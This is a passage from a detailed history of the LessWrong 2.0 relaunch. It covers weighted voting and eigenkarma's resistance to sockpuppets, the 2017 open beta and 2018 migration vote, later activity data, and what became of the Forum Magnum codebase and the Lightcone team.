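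The team also wanted to spread the work among more people. Users above a certain karma level would be able to flag spam, hiding it from everyone except moderators until a moderator had checked it. Anyone who misused the flag would lose it. A larger group of trusted users, the Sunshine Regiment, would be able to hide comments, promote good writing and pause an argument to give both sides time to think. Its name came from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Pace was working on discussion norms, including ways to encourage people to summarize good conversations.

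Politics would remain strongly discouraged. The team was open to a separate area for experienced users, hidden from newcomers, where votes would count for less.

### Weighted votes and their limits

The new site gave more voting power to people with more karma. A vote's weight was the logarithm of the voter's karma to base 5, meaning the power to which 5 must be raised to reach that karma:

| Karma | Weight of one vote |
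|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 |
| 125 | 3 |
| 1,000 | about 4.3 |
| 10,000 | about 5.7 |

Each extra point of weight takes five times as much karma, so veterans have more influence than newcomers without overwhelming them. But people can gain weight by dividing their karma among several accounts, so the system would not have stopped Nier. One account with 1,000 karma has a weight of 4.3, while 40 accounts with 25 karma each have a combined weight of 80. The 40 accounts therefore have about 19 times the power of the single one, which is still better than the 40 times they would have if every account had an equal vote.

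During the closed beta, one tester objected that karma measured quantity more than quality, because people who post often collect more votes. He offered a formula as an illustration:

K = (U − 3D) × P^0.3 / R

Here U and D are a user's total upvotes and downvotes, P is the number of posts and comments, and R is how many times people have read them. Suppose one writer has 100 upvotes from 10 posts and 1,000 reads, another has 200 upvotes from 100 posts and 10,000 reads, and neither has any downvotes. The first scores about 0.20 and the second about 0.08, although the second has twice as many upvotes. Another tester replied that dividing by reads would penalize popular articles, since later readers are less likely to upvote a post that already has a high score. A third thought rewarding quantity was useful because it made new sockpuppets take more effort.

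### Eigenkarma

The team's more ambitious proposal was eigenkarma, in which a person's vote counts for more if trusted people have upvoted that person. Habryka took the idea from "eigendemocracy", a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Eigenkarma resembles PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links they received from other highly ranked pages. The calculation is circular, because each person's trust depends on other people's trust, but it can be solved with linear algebra.

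Take three users. A votes only for B, B divides votes evenly between A and C, and C votes only for A. Each user passes on all their trust in proportion to their votes, so the weights a, b and c must satisfy:

- a = b/2 + c
- b = a
- c = b/2
- a + b + c = 1

The solution is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. If everyone passes on trust again, these weights stay the same. Mathematicians call such a stable set of values an eigenvector, which gives the system its name.

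Two sockpuppets, D and E, now join and vote only for each other. If all five accounts start with 0.2, D and E keep swapping their trust and stay at 0.2 each. The real users share the remaining 0.6, which settles at 0.24 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.12 for C. Each fake account then has more trust than C, even though no real user has voted for it. Creating more fake accounts would make this worse.

The solution is to give all the initial trust to accounts that the site's managers choose. If A starts with 1 and everyone else with 0, the trust spreads to B and C and settles at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 again. D and E get nothing, because no trust reaches them. One commenter on Habryka's plan argued for this and said that anyone who found it unfair should stop pursuing fairness, because a system that treats all accounts equally is easy to attack with fake ones.

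However, named accounts do not protect the system from a careless vote. Suppose C starts dividing votes evenly between A and D. Trust can now flow to the sockpuppets, D and E, but never back, so they eventually collect all of it. The system can limit the damage by returning some trust to the named accounts in every round. If 15% goes back to A each time, D and E end up with about 32% between them, which is a lot for one user's mistake, so moderators would still need to inspect votes.

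Vaniver doubted that eigenkarma was worth the extra complexity. He thought that voting of any kind brought a huge benefit, simple weighting added a small one, and elaborate schemes added little more. He expected scores from eigenkarma and a simple weighted system to correlate very closely, probably above 0.95, although nobody had calculated the figure. This is plausible for ordinary users, since simple weighting already makes a respected user's upvote count for more. The two systems would differ most in how they scored isolated groups of fake accounts, and an overall correlation could easily miss that difference.

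LessWrong does not appear to have adopted eigenkarma. *Vote strength*, a later explanation of the site's rules, says that a normal vote is worth one point from a user with no karma and two from a user with 1,000. The weight depends on the voter's total karma, not on trust traced back to named accounts.

Volunteers outside the site's team later built their own version. In *EigenKarma*, a 2023 post about the prototype, they suggested that LessWrong could use it, but commenters discussed that only as a possibility. Their version starts from each reader instead of a few named accounts, so a million fake upvotes make no difference to someone who trusts none of the voters. It also has no overall score, which one commenter pointed out would make it harder to tell what the community as a whole was paying attention to. Salamon had wanted LessWrong to restore that kind of common knowledge.

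## The open beta, the vote and what happened to activity

Vaniver announced the public test on 15 September 2017 in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*. From 20 September, anyone could open an account at lesserwrong.com, which already held a copy of the old site's posts, comments and accounts. When the test ended, users who had at least 1,000 karma on 13 September would vote on whether the new site should take over the lesswrong.com address. If they voted yes, the team would import anything posted on the old site in the meantime and switch the address. If they voted no, LessWrong would probably become an archive.

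A reader asked whether this meant that LessWrong would either change permanently or close to new posts, and was told yes. Vaniver had offered nearly the same choice in December 2015, but this time people could try the replacement before deciding.

The site opened on the afternoon of the 20th, and some people could not log in. The old site stored passwords only in scrambled form and the new one scrambled them differently, so returning users had to request a new password by email. Some never received the email, which a developer eventually traced to a mistake in the site's mail settings that made strict spam filters reject the messages. One user suggested scrambling the old scrambled passwords a second time, so that nobody would need a new one. Six months later Habryka asked LessWrong readers how to make the old logins work, and about a day later he announced that they worked.

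### Would better software bring anyone back?

Some users doubted that the team was working on the right problem. In July 2017, during the closed beta, one of them posted *LessWrong Is Not about Forum Software, LessWrong Is about Posts*. The user proposed reviving the site by getting Yudkowsky back, then Scott Alexander, and keeping Gwern, a prolific essayist who had never left, and predicted that more or less everyone else would follow. If Yudkowsky and Alexander no longer wrote much about rationality, the user argued, the site should change its subject to suit them.

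The team replied that it knew how much the two writers mattered. But it suspected that software was one reason Yudkowsky preferred Facebook, where he could moderate more easily and with less pushback. It also thought little of his new writing had the broad appeal of the Sequences or the Harry Potter story. Other commenters saw no reason for a writer with a working blog to return, since a link was enough to reach LessWrong's readers. One hoped for prominent new writers instead, and suspected that Nier's sockpuppets had already driven a few away.

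The team tried both approaches. It asked Yudkowsky to publish *Inadequate Equilibria*, his book about how civilizations get stuck, on the new site to attract people early on. He began on 28 October, about five weeks after the opening. This was sensible, but it means that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the software from the effect of the return of the site's most famous author.

Another objection came from a commenter who thought Habryka's account of the decline left out a group of regulars who had made the old site worth reading. The commenter described them as lazy, insightful and unusual people who argued with one another because they enjoyed it. The commenter believed that ideological newcomers had helped drive them off, and that people across the English-speaking world had also lost interest in open argument and long debates online. Better moderation might deal with the newcomers,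 but a new website could do little about that wider cultural change.

A third critic worried about people who had never joined. This person found the rationalist community off-putting despite being the kind of reader it should attract, and asked whether the team had interviewed any psychologists, national security staff, senior political advisers or synthetic biologists. The critic also wanted fewer Harry Potter references and a different name for the Sunshine Regiment, whose name also embarrassed at least one other user.

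The team replied that most popular forums are strange and have a strong culture of their own, and that following this advice would make LessWrong boring. It added that some of the site's oddities came from people who had thought hard about how to hold a discussion. The critic answered that the names were a lesser point than the team's designing for the users it already had, and that it should talk to the people it wanted to attract. A newcomer, the critic argued, might want to join an intellectual community without joining a group of friends with the same hobbies and jokes. The user John_Maxwell doubted that the two could be separated, because scientists also tend to like the culture of science, and LessWrong's members already had a wider range of expertise than a typical university department.

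The critic was right about the interviews, which could not explain why a biologist looked at the front page once and left.

### Slow pages and a second interface

The more common complaints were about using the site. A week after the opening, in *Speed & Performance is our current top priority* (2017), the team admitted that pages sometimes took more than ten seconds to load. New posts could fail to appear where they should, and a page could reload and delete an unfinished comment. The team had first tried to match the old site's features so that it could import the old data, and had left speed and polish for later. It had already answered more than 200 support questions and logged over 60 user-reported problems. It now stopped most work on new features and started a stripped-down version at lessestwrong.com, where it planned to add features back only if they did not slow down reading.

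Many users also found the design confusing. A large block of classic essays filled the top of the front page, so people who had read them years ago had to scroll past them on every visit. One user could not tell what made a post "Featured" or "Frontpage", or whether some posts appeared in neither list. Comments were no longer in clearly separate boxes, which made them harder to skim. Another user put off learning the site and advised the team not to change a dozen things at once, because even improvements take getting used to.

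The new site also brought back downvotes. One person received six on three comments, felt terrible all evening, and preferred the old site, where downvotes were still disabled. Someone else disliked the new design but told the organizers of the community's annual survey that the change in posting habits made up for it: people had stopped worrying so much about whether a post was good enough, and "suddenly we're getting posts from everyone again". Habryka had hoped for this when he removed the choice between Main and Discussion.

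By February 2018 a programmer called clone of saturn had released GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site. Another user, Said Achmiz, made its themes and wrote much of its browser code. According to *An alternative way to browse LessWrong 2.0*, GreaterWrong fetched the same posts and comments through GraphQL, the main site's query language, but displayed them in a simpler form that loaded quickly on cheap phones and old computers. It showed every comment in a thread at once and let people write in plain Markdown. Readers could choose among six themes.

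People could log in to GreaterWrong with their ordinary LessWrong passwords, which worried some users. One user trusted its makers but did not want people to get used to typing their passwords into unofficial copies of the site. Clone of saturn agreed and hoped to set up a login that did not require trusting him. The LessWrong team welcomed the competition. One developer's favourite feature was the automatic table of contents, which the team had been meaning to build for the main site.

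GreaterWrong solved the speed problem for people who knew about it. In March 2018 one user thought most of the people he talked to were using it, but Habryka replied that the main site had 30 times as much traffic. Both could be right, since regulars who discuss website design aren't typical users.

### The vote

The beta lasted six months. On 11 March 2018, in *Leaving beta*, Vaniver opened the promised vote. The new site would take over the address unless a majority voted against it. He still thought the old site could not continue as it was, because its recent discussions put newcomers off. Trike Apps had also had trouble installing security updates on the old code and no longer wanted to maintain it. Unless another team came forward, the alternative was a static archive of the old essays.

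Some users wanted a third option, to move later. One of them, Sniffnoy, called the comment editor "seriously bad". It displayed italics as a word processor does, but also converted Markdown symbols as people typed. It therefore treated the underscores in a web address as Markdown for italics and deleted them, which broke the link. Habryka offered to switch off the automatic conversion, and pointed out that users could already choose a plain Markdown editor in their settings. Others praised the same editor because they could paste in a long essay from Google Docs with its formatting intact.

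The organizer of the San Francisco meetup had a more serious concern. LessWrong was still the meetup's main source of newcomers, and many had found it by accident, because the old site listed upcoming meetups beside every page. The new site had only just gained a meetup section. The team agreed that meetups mattered but did not want to restore the sidebar, because it wanted each page to hold a reader's attention on one thing. It also worried about the impression a board-game night on the front page would give of LessWrong. One user replied that the team's priorities were wrong if the organizers' concerns were not in the top three.

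Voting closed on 18 March. Vaniver gave the result in *LW Migration Announcement* (2018):

| | Number | Share of votes | Share of eligible users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the new site | 102 | 87% | 27% |
| Archive LessWrong | 15 | 13% | 4% |
| Did not vote | 259 | | 69% |

The result is clear, but it is weak evidence of how much people liked the new site. Someone who preferred the old site but did not want LessWrong to close had good reason to vote for the move. One user who was disappointed with the design voted for the move because the conversation was now on the new site. Another, who had not yet received a voting link, would rather have made LessWrong read-only than let the new site replace it. The low turnout is also hard to interpret. Karma never expires, so many eligible users may have left years earlier, and at least one arrived a few hours after the week-long vote had closed.

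The move began at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March. Trike copied the old database and sent it to the team. The plan was for lesswrong.com to start pointing to the new servers an hour later, while the import continued in the background. By 7.40 p.m. Habryka had announced on LessWrong that the address had been transferred. Old links still worked, and the team added users' old karma to what they had earned during the beta.

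### Activity after the relaunch

The best figures on what followed come from *Data Analysis of LW*, which Ruben Bloom, the team's analyst, published in May 2019. He wanted to know whether the new site was attracting new people or just relying on a loyal core from the old one. For each of four activities (posting, commenting, voting and viewing), he sorted each month's logged-in users by how long ago they had first done it: up to 90 days, up to a year, up to two years, or longer. He called the first group new users and smoothed the results over three months.

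| Measure | Old site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| People posting each month | | About 75% of earlier levels |
| New posters each month | | About the same as before |
| New voters and viewers each month | | Consistently more than before |
| People commenting each month | | Nowhere near earlier levels |
| Median length of a post | About 500 words | About 1,000 words |
| Days per month the median user visited | 4–5 (until 2014) | 2–3 |
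| New users who returned in the first month | About 30% | About 30% |
| New users who returned after three months | About 20% | About 5% |

Posting, voting and viewing all turned upwards around the opening in September and October 2017. People who had first voted within the past two years made up 60% of the new site's voters, so it had clearly done more than bring old users back. But some of these apparent newcomers were old users who had opened a second account at the launch, so the true share of newcomers was lower. The viewing figures undercount readers after March 2018, when everyone was logged out, because people who only read had no need to log in again. Bloom also left out views by people who were not logged in, which were more than ten times as numerous as logged-in views.

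Bloom had little confidence in the retention figures, which came from a quick look at the data. If they are right, the new site was as good as the old one at getting people to come back once and much worse at keeping them. That would fit his finding that most measures had barely grown since the launch, because about as many people left as arrived.

A team member suggested in the comments that even a slight improvement in retention would therefore produce exponential growth. That is true only if the site attracts more newcomers as it grows. Suppose that each month 100 people join, however large the site is, and 20% of users leave. The site settles at 500 users, because at that size 100 leave each month. If the team cuts departures to 19%, the site grows to only about 526 users.

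*Inadequate Equilibria* can explain only part of the rise in posting, though it may explain more than the new software does, because Bloom's turning point covers both the opening and the book. Posting was still at about three-quarters of its earlier level a year and a half later, whereas the writers who answered Salamon's call in 2016 had made a visible difference for about two weeks. The new site also had full-time staff, working moderation tools and a steady supply of posts, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

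The revival failed most clearly in comments. In late 2018 Achmiz published graphs of posts per month and comments per post over the site's whole history. One reader concluded that the relaunch had hardly changed anything, and thought that attention-seeking kept up the number of posts and that comments per post, which were slowly falling, were a better sign of health. Another reader missed the time when LessWrong received hundreds of comments a day and he had to write his own program to keep up. He found it strange that posts about AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend) now drew fewer comments than posts about decision theory once had, although many more people must be working on alignment.

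The team answered that its own graphs looked different, particularly for the number of posts. It had removed spam and counted by month, while Achmiz's figures appeared to be weekly. The launch was fairly easy to see in the team's graphs, and the median number of comments per post had risen a little. The team thought the average had probably stayed about the same, which it attributed mainly to the departure of Scott Alexander, whose posts had always drawn enormous numbers of comments. But it agreed that the relaunch had done relatively little for the total number of comments.

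A separate graph showing karma rising sharply relative to the number of comments is not evidence of recovery, because the new site had changed the rules on voting for one's own work and given veterans' votes more weight. The same level of approval therefore produced a higher score.

The commenter who missed the old arguers therefore had a point. Most of the site's writers had returned, but the discussion had not recovered. The posts had also changed. They were now about as long as those in the old Main section, but there were far more of them. Short, casual posts had mostly disappeared, and people may have less to say under a finished essay than under a half-formed question. Bloom noted that many of the old site's most important contributors still visited but rarely wrote anything. They were at least reading the same posts, which was part of what Salamon had asked for.

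### The later life of the code and the team

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) needed to replace the ageing software behind the Effective Altruism Forum. In its *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*, CEA said it had chosen LessWrong's new code and promised to carry over existing posts, accounts and karma. At first CEA kept its own copy of the code and regularly updated it to match LessWrong's. In 2021 the two teams combined their versions into a single codebase called Forum Magnum, as a LessWrong developer explained in the comments on *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*.

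LessWrong's team also used the code for the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. The team, now called Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote in December 2025 that learning the field from public material in 2017 had taken more than 200 hours, if it was possible, because so much knowledge passed through conversations with a few researchers. It estimated that by 2020 many people could get started in the field with 20 to 30 hours of reading the best posts. The team was judging its own work, but Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

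The team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure in October 2021, when LessWrong became one of several projects. It now also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and built the website for AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. The new site started with $90,000, whereas Lightcone said it needed about $2 million for 2026 and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. By June 2026, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed $1,457,155.

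By its own account, LessWrong had its biggest year yet in 2025, with almost twice as many visitors as in previous years and about 65% more visits and page views. Much of this growth probably reflects public interest in AI rather than anything the team decided in 2017. Hundreds to thousands of people now reach the site through chatbots every day. People also use chatbots to help write posts. The amount of new material more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text, so the team had to rebuild its moderation tools.

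Several ideas from 2017 remain on the site. Votes still carry different weights. Habryka had planned a section for short, rough posts without knowing how to build it, and it became Shortform. He had also wanted a second kind of vote, and readers can now mark whether they agree with a comment separately from whether they think it is good.

Less of the software is left. The programmers first used Vulcan as a ready-made framework, but then made their own copy and changed it so much that LessWrong's guide to the code warns newcomers about relying on Vulcan's instructions. Postgres has replaced the original database, Mongo. In 2025 the team spent about eight months of staff time moving the site to Next.js, a newer framework. They kept React, which draws the pages, but removed or replaced much of the code that connected it to the rest of the site.

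The reasons resemble the complaints about the old site. In the comments on *LessWrong is migrating hosting providers (report bugs!)* (2025), a developer described a system full of special, undocumented ways of doing ordinary things. Someone who worked on LessWrong one month in three would ask Habryka for the standard method, follow his answer, and then learn from another colleague that it was out of date. AI coding assistants also had trouble working out which method to use. Putting a new version of the site online often took more than 20 minutes, and undoing a bad one took as long again. Even so, one of the developers thought the project was a mistake when it began and hadn't changed their mind by the end.

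CEA did not follow LessWrong to the new version. In June 2026 CEA's *EA Forum Update* described the code the forum had shared with LessWrong as old, expensive to host and slow to repair, when CEA had less than one full-time engineer for it. CEA decided to build its own new codebase, also on Next.js. One reader asked why it didn't use one of the roughly 10,000 existing forum programs. Another answered that those were generic or bad, and lacked the forum's karma, polls and separate votes for agreement.
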